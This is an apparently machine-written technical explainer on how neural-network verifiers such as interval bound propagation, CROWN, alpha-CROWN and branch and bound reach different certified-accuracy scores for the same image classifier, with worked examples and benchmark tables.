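# How the choice of verifier changes the certified accuracy reported for a neural network

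## What certified accuracy measures and why it depends on a verifier

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly to notice. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. They can test a network's resistance by attacking it and counting the images on which the attack fails. They can also use a program called a verifier to try to prove, for each image, that no permitted alteration changes the answer. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that a stated verifier proves robust to every permitted alteration within stated limits on time and hardware.

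Certified accuracy is the main score in research on certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove. The score depends on the trained network, but also on how good the verifier is and how long it ran. Results tables usually print it next to the name of a training method, as if it were a property of the network alone.

### Robustness at one input

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, written as a list of $d$ pixel values, and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The permitted alterations form a set around $x$, here the l-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$:

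$$B_\epsilon(x)=\{x' : \max_k |x'_k-x_k|\le \epsilon\}$$

Each pixel value may move by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the rest. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets every colour value shift by eight of its 255 brightness steps. The network is robust at $x$, whose correct class is $y$, if it predicts $y$ for every $x'$ in the ball. It is convenient to put this in terms of margins. The margin over a rival class $i$ is $m_i(x')=f_y(x')-f_i(x')$, and the network is robust at $x$ exactly when

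$$\min_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\ \min_{i\ne y}\ m_i(x')>0$$

Many verifiers compute a lower bound $\underline m_i$ on the margin over class $i$ instead of its exact minimum. If $\underline m_i$ is positive for every rival class, the proof is complete. If some $\underline m_i$ is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, give an example with a small two-class network. The correct class beats its rival by at least 0.3 over the whole input region, so the network is robust there. But interval arithmetic, the bounding method that needs the least computation, gives a lower bound of only −0.6, so the proof fails.

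A verifier is sound if it never labels a non-robust input robust. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it would determine whether each input is robust, and incomplete if it can fail on a robust input however long it runs. Interval arithmetic is sound and incomplete. Complete verifiers typically split the problem into cases and bound each one, and in the worst case the number of cases is exponential. If time runs out before the verifier finishes, the input stays undecided and does not count towards certified accuracy.

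### Four accuracies in order

Take a fixed network, radius and test set. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly without any perturbation. Adversarial accuracy is the share on which a stated attack fails to cause an error. True robust accuracy is the share on which the network is correct over the whole ball, whether or not anyone can prove it. For any sound verifier,

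$$\text{certified}\ \le\ \text{true robust}\ \le\ \text{adversarial}\ \le\ \text{clean}$$

The first inequality holds because the verifier is sound, meaning that every input it proves robust is in fact robust. The second holds because a robust input has no misclassified point in its ball, so no attack can find one. The third holds because the unperturbed image lies in its own ball, so an input that the network gets wrong without any perturbation counts as a success for the attacker.

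Each inequality can be strict. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example for the second, using an image of a handwritten eight. The paper tests the image with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps towards higher loss and clips the result back into the ball. PGD failed to change the network's answer in 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, but exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a two.

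Certified accuracy can be far below adversarial accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a network on PGD attacks for the CIFAR-10 image set at radius 2/255. Its clean accuracy was 88.67% and its adversarial accuracy was 72.41%. They put its certified accuracy at about zero because their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, but on this evidence the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 72.41%.

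For a fixed radius and test set, certified accuracy depends on the network, the verifier and the verifier's budget, whereas true robust accuracy depends only on the network. Changing the verifier or the budget can therefore change certified accuracy even if the network's weights stay the same. Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the verified error rate of a network "varies greatly with the verification method". The definitions in use do not always reflect this dependence. *CTBENCH* counts an input as certifiably robust if it is robust and some sound verifier certifies it. Taken literally, this makes certified accuracy equal to true robust accuracy, because a complete verifier with unlimited time would certify every robust input. The published figures, however, come from one verifier with a time limit. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit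 and Hoos (2026) define the score by complete verification and leave the budget out of the definition, though they also observe that hard cases often cannot be verified within reasonable budgets.

A network with higher certified accuracy is not necessarily more robust. If network P has a certified accuracy of 60% and network Q has one of 55%, Q may still be more robust, because more of its robust inputs may have been left unproved, even if the same verifier checked both networks. One network is certain to have the higher true robust accuracy only when its certified accuracy exceeds the other's adversarial accuracy.

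### Why nobody simply computes the true value

The obvious remedy is to run a complete verifier until it has settled every input. Complexity theory explains why this is rarely possible.

The networks consist of linear layers and ReLUs, units that output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. A ReLU is on when it passes $z$ through and off when it outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and minimising a margin becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a naive solver may have to solve up to $2^n$ sub-problems for a network with $n$ ReLUs. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, which gives $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, sub-problems. Their solver still proved several properties of these networks because it could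 skip many of the ReLUs during the search.

Katz and colleagues also stated that the verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the argument and repaired it. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, so the hardness comes from the on/off choice at each ReLU. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, treats l-infinity robustness of a classifier directly and places it in co-NP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a short certificate. For a non-robust input, the certificate lists the state of each ReLU and the output condition that fails, and a linear program checks it. Nobody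 knows a comparably short certificate that exists for every robust input, and a verifier may have to rule out combinations of ReLU states one by one.

For a network with $\ell$ layers, at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer and $d$ inputs, brute-force enumeration of the linear pieces takes time of order $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this is essentially optimal in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logical problems take exponential time to solve. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, which makes the exponent far too large for enumeration to be practical. Approximation does not help in general, because they also show that approximating the maximum output of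 a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. For l1 perturbations, which limit the sum of the pixel changes, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest harmful perturbation within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons.

These are statements about the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the whole ball needs no case split. Unstable neurons, which are on for some permitted perturbations and off for others, slow verification down. An evaluation on thousands of images therefore still needs a time limit. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a relaxed version of the problem when that ran out, and counted the image as attackable if both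 failed. Their verified error was therefore only an upper bound, even though the solver was complete in principle, and they noted that it might overstate the exact error.

### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Certified training changes the network so that proofs become easier. Ordinary training minimises a loss $L$ that is large when the network is wrong. Training for robustness aims at the worst-case loss over the ball, $L^*=\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}L(f(x'),y)$, and computing $L^*$ exactly is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at a point $x_{\text{adv}}$ that an attack has found. Since that point is only one member of the ball, its loss is a lower bound. Certified training in its original form takes the verifier's margin bounds instead. For the usual cross-entropy loss this gives

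$$L_{\text{ver}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-\underline m_i}\Big)$$

The loss rises as any margin falls, so replacing each margin with a guaranteed lower bound cannot decrease the loss. Hence $L_{\text{adv}}\le L^*\le L_{\text{ver}}$.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the oldest of the methods whose scores appear in later sections. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer, and trains the network on the resulting $L_{\text{ver}}$. Gowal and colleagues describe the computation as comparable to two forward passes through the network. They had to stabilise training by slowly raising the radius from zero. Current versions add a special initialisation and regularisation.

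*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which keeps interval bounds for the inner layers and computes tighter linear bounds for the output. The training loss combines margin bounds of both kinds and can shift towards using only the interval bounds as training proceeds.

Both methods minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so they are called sound, but they produce networks with low clean accuracy. Interval bounds are loose, so the loss penalises errors that no perturbation can cause, and training to lower the bounds also lowers accuracy. Training with tighter bounds has tended to produce worse networks, which researchers attribute to a harder optimisation problem. The newer methods therefore still use interval bounds but no longer guarantee that the loss is an upper bound.

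SABR, from Müller and colleagues, first runs an attack to find a point in the ball with high loss. It then propagates intervals for a small box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ near that point, instead of for the whole ball. This is the same as IBP at $\lambda=1$ and approaches adversarial training as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which splits the network into two parts. It propagates intervals through the first part, then runs an attack on the second part from inside the resulting box. The overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

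MTL-IBP, introduced by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, is the simplest to write down. It minimises $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{ver}}$, with $\alpha$ held constant between 0 and 1. TAPS is designed to estimate the worst-case loss precisely, but De Palma and colleagues found that a closer estimate does not necessarily yield a better network.

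Papers describe SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP as "unsound" training, but the word applies only to the loss. A sound verifier checks the finished network afterwards, and its certificates are as valid as those for an IBP network. Networks from the newer methods can be harder to certify, and they became practical because branch-and-bound verifiers improved. The choice of verifier also affects training. De Palma and colleagues note that the best $\alpha$ is larger for less precise verifiers. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, checked by branch and bound, they found the best trade-offs with $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 at radius 2/255 and around 0.5 at radius 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective.

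### The usual test settings

Most comparisons use the same few settings: MNIST (handwritten digits) at radii 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet (200 classes) at 1/255. The usual architecture is CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. The *CTBENCH* results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 all use CNN7 and one branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB. They show the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for each training method.

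| Training method | Clean (%) | Adversarial (%) | Certified (%) | Adversarial minus certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 | 1.35 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 1.95 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 1.88 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 3.28 |

The last column gives the most that any stronger sound verifier could add to the certified score. This is a tenth of a point for the IBP network but more than three points for the MTL-IBP network, so a better verifier or a longer timeout could raise the scores of the newer methods while barely changing those of the older ones. The SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP networks would still rank above the other three, because each has a certified accuracy higher than the others' adversarial accuracy. But the ranges between certified and adversarial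 accuracy overlap for these three networks, so which of them is the most robust remains open. At 8/255, the certified scores of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are even closer, at 35.28%, 35.34% and 35.41%. This spread of 0.13 points is smaller than the share of inputs neither proved nor successfully attacked, which is 0.61 points for MTL-IBP and 0.77 for SABR.

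## How interval, linear and branch-and-bound verifiers reach different verdicts

A verifier fails to certify a robust image when its lower bound on some margin is too loose. A network with only linear layers would be easy to bound exactly, so verifiers differ mainly in how they handle the ReLUs. A network with three ReLUs is enough to show most of the differences.

Layer $k$ of a network computes $z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)}$ from the previous layer's output. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU, giving $h^{(k)}=\mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(k)})$. Subtracting row $i$ of the last layer from row $y$, the row for the correct class, makes the margin over class $i$ an output of the network, which a verifier can bound directly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* and note there that this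 gives a better bound than treating the two scores separately. Separate bounds pair the lowest score of the correct class with the highest score of class $i$, even if no single image produces both.

The example network has one input $x$, which may take any value from −1 to 1, and one rival class. Its margin is

$$m(x)=c-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

where $c$ is a constant. For positive $x$ the three ReLU terms add up to $-x+2x+0=x$. For negative $x$ only the last one is non-zero, and it equals $-x$. The margin is therefore $c+|x|$, and its true minimum is $c$, at $x=0$.

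### Interval bound propagation

IBP starts with an interval for each pixel and works forwards, one layer at a time. Let $\mu$ be the vector of interval midpoints entering a linear layer and $r$ the vector of half-widths. The intervals leaving the layer run from $\underline z$ to $\overline z$, where

$$\underline z=W\mu-|W|\,r+b,\qquad \overline z=W\mu+|W|\,r+b$$

and $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU never decreases, so the interval after it runs from $\mathrm{ReLU}(\underline z)$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(\overline z)$. At the last layer, $\underline z$ contains the lower bounds on the margins. For $L$ layers of $n$ neurons each, the cost is of order $Ln^2$.

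In the example, IBP gives the intervals $[0,1]$, $[0,2]$ and $[0,1]$ for the outputs of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The lowest margin these intervals allow is $c-1+0+0=c-1$, which requires $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)=0$. No input gives both values, because the first occurs only at $x=1$ and the second only when $x\le 0$. IBP still allows the combination because it bounds each ReLU separately and ignores that all three depend on the same $x$.

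### CROWN

CROWN preserves some of that information by bounding the margin with a linear function of the input. Suppose that the input $z$ of a ReLU lies in an interval $[l,u]$. If $u\le 0$ the output is zero, and if $l\ge 0$ the output is $z$, so neither case needs an approximation. If $l<0<u$ the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

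The upper line is the chord from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$. Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. CROWN usually sets $\alpha=1$ if $u\ge|l|$ and $\alpha=0$ otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is $\alpha l^2/2+(1-\alpha)u^2/2$.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs plus a constant. A lower bound on the sum needs the lower line for each ReLU with a positive weight and the chord for each ReLU with a negative weight. After this replacement the bound is linear in $z^{(L-1)}$, and substituting $z^{(L-1)}=W^{(L-1)}h^{(L-2)}+b^{(L-1)}$ expresses it in terms of the ReLUs one layer further down. Repeating the two steps until the input layer gives a vector $a$ and a number $q$ such that

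$$m_i(x')\ \ge\ a^\top x'+q\quad\text{for all }x'\in B_\epsilon(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \underline m_i=a^\top x+q-\epsilon\,\lVert a\rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $a$. The last term appears because the worst perturbation moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the linear function.

All of this requires an interval $[l,u]$ for every ReLU. CROWN computes these intervals by running the same backward procedure, treating each inner neuron as the output, and this accounts for most of its computation. In total, CROWN takes on the order of $L^2n^3$ operations, about $Ln$ times as many as IBP. CROWN-IBP gets the inner intervals from IBP instead, so it needs only on the order of $Ln^2K$ operations for $K$ classes, according to Zhang and colleagues (2019).

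*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on a small MNIST network with a single GPU, IBP took 0.006 seconds per image, CROWN-IBP took 0.011 seconds and full CROWN took 0.25 seconds. For a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, full CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory for a single image.

In the example all three ReLUs are unstable. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a negative weight, so CROWN replaces it with its chord $(x+1)/2$. The other two have positive weights and intervals with $u=|l|$, so the usual rule gives the lower lines $2x$ and $-x$. The result is

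$$m(x)\ \ge\ c-\tfrac{x+1}{2}+2x-x\ =\ c-\tfrac12+\tfrac{x}{2}$$

The right-hand side is lowest at $x=-1$, where it equals $c-1$. In the CROWN-IBP paper, Zhang and colleagues choose slope 0 when $u=|l|$, which changes the bound to $c-\frac12-\frac x2$. Its lowest value is also $c-1$, at $x=1$. Half of the 1 lost from the bound comes from the chord, which lies 0.5 above the ReLU at $x=0$, and the other half comes from the remaining slope of $\pm\frac12$.

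### Alpha-CROWN

A better choice of lower lines removes the leftover slope. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat the slopes as variables and look for the values that give the highest bound. With $N$ unstable neurons,

$$\underline m_i=\max_{\alpha\in[0,1]^N}\ \min_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\big(a(\alpha)^\top x'+q(\alpha)\big)$$

The inner minimum has the same closed form as in CROWN, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient ascent, clipping each one to between 0 and 1 after every step. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any step, and its verdict may depend on the number of steps. Plain CROWN has no such setting, and *Beta-CROWN (2021)* notes that plain CROWN's bounds cannot improve with more running time.

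Let $\alpha_2$ be the slope for $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ in the example and $\alpha_3$ the slope for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The linear bound becomes $c-\frac12+(2\alpha_2-\alpha_3-\frac12)\,x$, and its lowest value on $[-1,1]$ is

$$c-\tfrac12-\big|\,2\alpha_2-\alpha_3-\tfrac12\,\big|$$

Choosing $\alpha_2=\frac14$ and $\alpha_3=0$ makes the last term vanish, so alpha-CROWN proves that the margin is at least $c-0.5$.

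### The limit for relaxations of single neurons

Tuning the slopes further cannot raise this bound, because the remaining error comes from relaxing each neuron separately. A convex relaxation of a ReLU replaces the exact relation $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with a convex set of pairs $(z,h)$ that contains every exact pair. For an unstable neuron, the smallest such set is a triangle bounded by $h\ge 0$, $h\ge z$ and the chord. Minimising the margin over all the triangles together is a linear program (LP).

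For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in the example, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are exact input-output pairs, so every convex relaxation of that neuron must also contain their midpoint, $(0,\frac12)$. The other two ReLUs output 0 at $x=0$. The relaxed network therefore allows the outputs $\frac12$, 0 and 0 at $x=0$, which give a margin of $c-\frac12$. If $c=0.25$, this margin is negative, so no verifier that relaxes one neuron at a time can prove robustness over the whole interval, however long it runs, even though the network is robust.

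Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to alpha-CROWN when the intervals $[l,u]$ stay fixed. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues that the best slopes then give the same value as the LP.

In deeper networks, however, the inner intervals also depend on the slopes, and tighter intervals give smaller triangles. An LP must hold the intervals constant, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. Alpha-CROWN can optimise the intervals together with the final bound. In one illustration by Xu and colleagues, the LP was much tighter than CROWN at first, but alpha-CROWN became tighter than the LP within 200 steps. A new LP built from the improved intervals was then slightly tighter than alpha-CROWN, as the limit implies. The three-ReLU example can't be improved this way, since the intervals for $x$, $2x$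 and $-x$ are already exact.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can get past the limit by splitting the problem into cases. If it splits the example at $x=0$, the state of every ReLU is known in each half. The margin is $c+x$ on $[0,1]$ and $c-x$ on $[-1,0]$. Both functions are linear with minimum $c$, so the bound is exact after one split.

A branch-and-bound verifier generally starts by bounding the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise it divides the problem into two cases and bounds each one, discards every case with a positive bound, and divides the rest again. It ends with a proof if no cases remain and with a refutation if it finds a misclassified point.

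A verifier can split either the input region or the states of the ReLUs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN (2026)*, a tutorial, describes splitting the input box into smaller boxes, where the linear relaxations are tighter. This suits problems with few inputs. Halving the range of every input of a CIFAR-10 image once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split ReLUs. They pick an unstable neuron $j$ and treat the cases $z_j\ge 0$ and $z_j<0$ separately.

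Splitting a ReLU makes that neuron linear, but CROWN-style bounds do not automatically restrict the input to match. Suppose the verifier switches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ on and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ off, as they are for positive $x$. The margin is then $c+x$. If the verifier still minimises this over the whole interval from −1 to 1, it gets $c-1$ at $x=-1$, which lies outside this case. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete, even after splitting every ReLU. They restored completeness by using an LP to detect impossible combinations of ReLU states, and ran the LP only when the number of unresolved cases reached a threshold.

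Beta-CROWN builds the split into the bound itself. Let $g$ be the function to minimise. For a neuron that the verifier has switched on,

$$\min_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x),\ z_j(x')\ge 0} g(x')\ \ \ge\ \ \max_{\beta\ge 0}\ \min_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\big(g(x')-\beta\,z_j(x')\big)$$

The inequality holds because subtracting $\beta z_j$ can only lower the value at points where $z_j\ge 0$. The $\beta$ term changes sign for a neuron that is switched off. In the case just described, setting $\beta=1$ for the neuron with input $x$ gives $c+x-x=c$, the exact answer. The verifier adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together by gradient ascent. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism (2026)* explains, this avoids solving an LP for each case and lets a GPU bound thousands of cases in parallel.

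The time a search takes is the number of cases multiplied by the average time spent bounding each one, so a tighter bound does not always make the search faster. Xu and colleagues compared their alpha-CROWN-based verifier with BaBSR, which solves an LP for each case. Both verifiers solved every problem in the easiest CIFAR-10 set within an hour per problem. BaBSR averaged 585 branches and 522.5 seconds, while the alpha-CROWN-based verifier averaged 2,589 branches but only 11.9 seconds. Dividing the averages gives about 0.9 seconds per branch for BaBSR and 0.005 for the alpha-CROWN-based verifier, which bounded up to 400 cases at once on a GPU.

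Verifiers with the same relaxation can also differ in which ReLU they split next and how often they recompute the inner intervals. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, used beta-CROWN bounds inside the OVAL verifier. They computed the inner intervals once, with alpha-CROWN, and did not update them after splits, so each case took less computation but had a looser bound. They also proposed a rule for choosing splits that reuses quantities from the previous bounding step and takes about as much computation as a single gradient. A rule that takes more computation may need fewer cases, so under a time limit either rule could settle images that the other leaves undecided.

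### Mixed-integer programming and constraints across neurons

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) writes the exact network as linear constraints plus one yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU. With $t=1$ for on and $t=0$ for off, the constraints are

$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le u\,t,\quad h\le z-l\,(1-t),\quad t\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting $t=1$ forces $h=z$, and setting $t=0$ forces $h=0$ and $z\le 0$. If $t$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again. A general-purpose solver therefore starts from the LP bound, which is $c-0.5$ in the example, and branches on the variables $t$ until it reaches $c$.

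MIP is complete but slow on larger networks. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the MIP-based verifier took an average of 1,462 seconds on the easy problems described above and left 16.5% unsolved after an hour. MIP can also tighten the intervals of neurons inside the network. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021) (2021)*, alpha-beta-CROWN used MIP for as many neurons as the time allowed, computed the remaining intervals with alpha-CROWN, and then started branch and bound.

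Another way past the single-neuron limit is to add constraints that link several neurons. Let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ be the outputs of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For every $x$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, so a verifier may add the constraint $h_1\le h_2$. This rules out the relaxed outputs $\frac12$, 0 and 0, and gives

$$m=c-h_1+h_2+h_3\ \ge\ c+h_3\ \ge\ c$$

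The bound is now exact without any split. Useful constraints are hard to find because a network with 10,000 unstable neurons has about 50 million pairs, and a verifier can examine only a small fraction of them.

*Beta-CROWN* lists kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA as incomplete verifiers that overcome the single-neuron limit in this way. MN-BaB, which produced the *CTBENCH* scores in the previous section, uses multi-neuron constraints within branch and bound. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to CROWN-style bounds. A cutting plane, such as $h_1\le h_2$, is an inequality that every exact solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate.

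The name of a verifier can stand for several algorithms. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' description of the current alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines alpha-CROWN, beta-CROWN and two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and uses MIP for smaller networks. For certified training, Kaulen and colleagues name OVAL and MN-BaB as the complete verifiers that earlier papers used.

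### Four scores for one network

To turn the bounds into certified accuracies, suppose the example network has a second input that determines $c$ and that no perturbation may change. The test set has four images, with $c$ equal to 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, and the unperturbed value of $x$ is 0 for all of them.

| True minimum margin $c$ | IBP | CROWN | Alpha-CROWN | One split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
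| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| **Certified accuracy** | **25%** | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** |

Every column uses the same weights. The network misclassifies the image with $c=-0.25$ even without a perturbation, so no sound verifier can certify it, and the true robust accuracy is 75%. IBP and CROWN fail to certify two robust images, and alpha-CROWN fails to certify one.

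The change in score depends on the margins as well as the verifier. IBP's bound is too low by 1 for every image in this test set, so IBP fails to certify robust images whose true minimum margin is 1 or less. If all three robust images had margins above 1, all four columns would show 75%. IBP training pushes networks toward this agreement because it raises the IBP bound. In a real network, the bound's error varies from image to image, so no single number can correct the score.

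### When CROWN is looser than IBP

CROWN and IBP tie in the example, and on many networks CROWN is far tighter, but with its usual slopes it can be looser. For the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.5$ with $x$ in $[-1,1.2]$, IBP gives the true minimum of 0.5, because the ReLU's output lies in $[0,1.2]$. For CROWN, $u=1.2$ exceeds $|l|=1$, so the usual rule sets the slope of the lower line to 1. The lower bound becomes $x+0.5$, which falls to −0.5 at $x=-1$, so CROWN fails to certify an input that IBP proves robust.

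The rule minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, but the final bound depends on the line's value at the worst point. With slope 1, the lower line allows an output of −1, although a ReLU's output is never negative. Slope 0 would have given a final bound of 0.5. Alpha-CROWN can find that slope, although Xu and colleagues caution that gradient steps are not generally guaranteed to find the best slopes.

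Researchers had noticed that CROWN often gave very loose bounds on networks trained with IBP. Lyu and colleagues studied this problem and showed that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which both bounding lines are horizontal. For an unstable neuron, IBP's lower line is $h=0$ and its upper line is $h=u$. They called a choice of lines "tight" if it is never looser than IBP's at any point of the interval. For an unstable ReLU, the tight lines are the chord above and a line with slope 0 below. They proved that with tight lines, CROWN-IBP is never looser than IBP, and full CROWN is never looser than CROWN-IBP. The usual slope rule has no such guarantee, because its lower line can have slope 1, which drops below zero when $z$ is negative.

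One test used a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, at radius 8/255. The mean lower bound on the margin was 2.125 with IBP, −12.0 with CROWN-IBP under the usual rule, and 2.152 with CROWN-IBP under the tight rule. A few very negative values can dominate a mean, but the three methods rank the same by the share of images without a proof, which was 70.10% with IBP, 85.66% under the usual rule and 70.01% under the tight rule. The table's caption gives 100 test images as the basis for these results, but 100 images cannot produce a percentage such as 70.10%.

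They did not run full CROWN on this network because it exceeded their GPU's memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. The measurements therefore show only that CROWN-IBP with the usual slopes can be much looser than IBP on a real network. The small example proves that full CROWN can also be looser than IBP.

The tight rule improved on IBP by only 0.027. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the many ReLUs in the IBP-trained network that stay off for every permitted perturbation. IBP and CROWN treat such neurons identically. In a normally trained network, they found that more than 95% of the neurons were unstable and that the linear bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP's. On their normally trained MNIST network, the usual slope rule also tended to beat the tight one. The better rule therefore depends on how the network was trained.

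### Cascades

A cascade of verifiers avoids having to choose one method in advance. It might run IBP on every image, then CROWN-IBP or alpha-CROWN on the images IBP fails to verify, and then branch and bound on those still unverified. The faster methods save time on easy images and may also verify images on which a slower method fails.

For example, a test set might contain two images. The first has the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.5$ on $[-1,1.2]$, which IBP proves is positive and CROWN does not. The second has the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+4)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)-0.5$ on $[-1,1]$. Both ReLUs are always on, so CROWN computes the exact margin, $x+1.5$, and finds its minimum, 0.5. IBP combines the lowest value of the first ReLU with the highest value of the second and gets $2-3-0.5=-1.5$. Each verifier alone certifies half of this test set, but a cascade of the two certifies all of it.

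In general, if the members of a cascade would certify the sets of images $C_1,\dots,C_k$ on their own, the cascade certifies their union. The union is at least as large as its largest member:

$$|C_1\cup\dots\cup C_k|\ \ge\ \max_j |C_j|$$

A cascade can do even better if its verifiers share bounds as well as verdicts. When IBP and CROWN give different intervals for the same inner neuron, both are valid, so the next verifier can use their intersection.

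A cascade counts an input as certified if any of its verifiers proves it robust, so its certified accuracy is never lower than that of any one verifier, provided each runs with the settings and time it would have had alone. If the verifiers share one time limit, an early one can use up seconds that branch and bound needed, though IBP's few milliseconds hardly matter. Every verifier must also be sound, because the cascade counts false proofs too.

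## The same networks checked by different verifiers

Two papers that report different certified accuracies usually differ in the network as well as the verifier. Measuring the verifier's effect requires running at least two verifiers on the same weights. Müller and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2022, when they introduced SABR. To judge older networks by the same standard as their own, they ran MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, on networks that other groups had published, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

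| Network | Radius | Published certified (%) | Certified by MN-BaB (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 2/255 | 60.5 | 61.02 | 66.17 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 53.97 | 58.19 | 59.58 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 27.5 | 27.60 | 31.81 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.30 | 35.43 |

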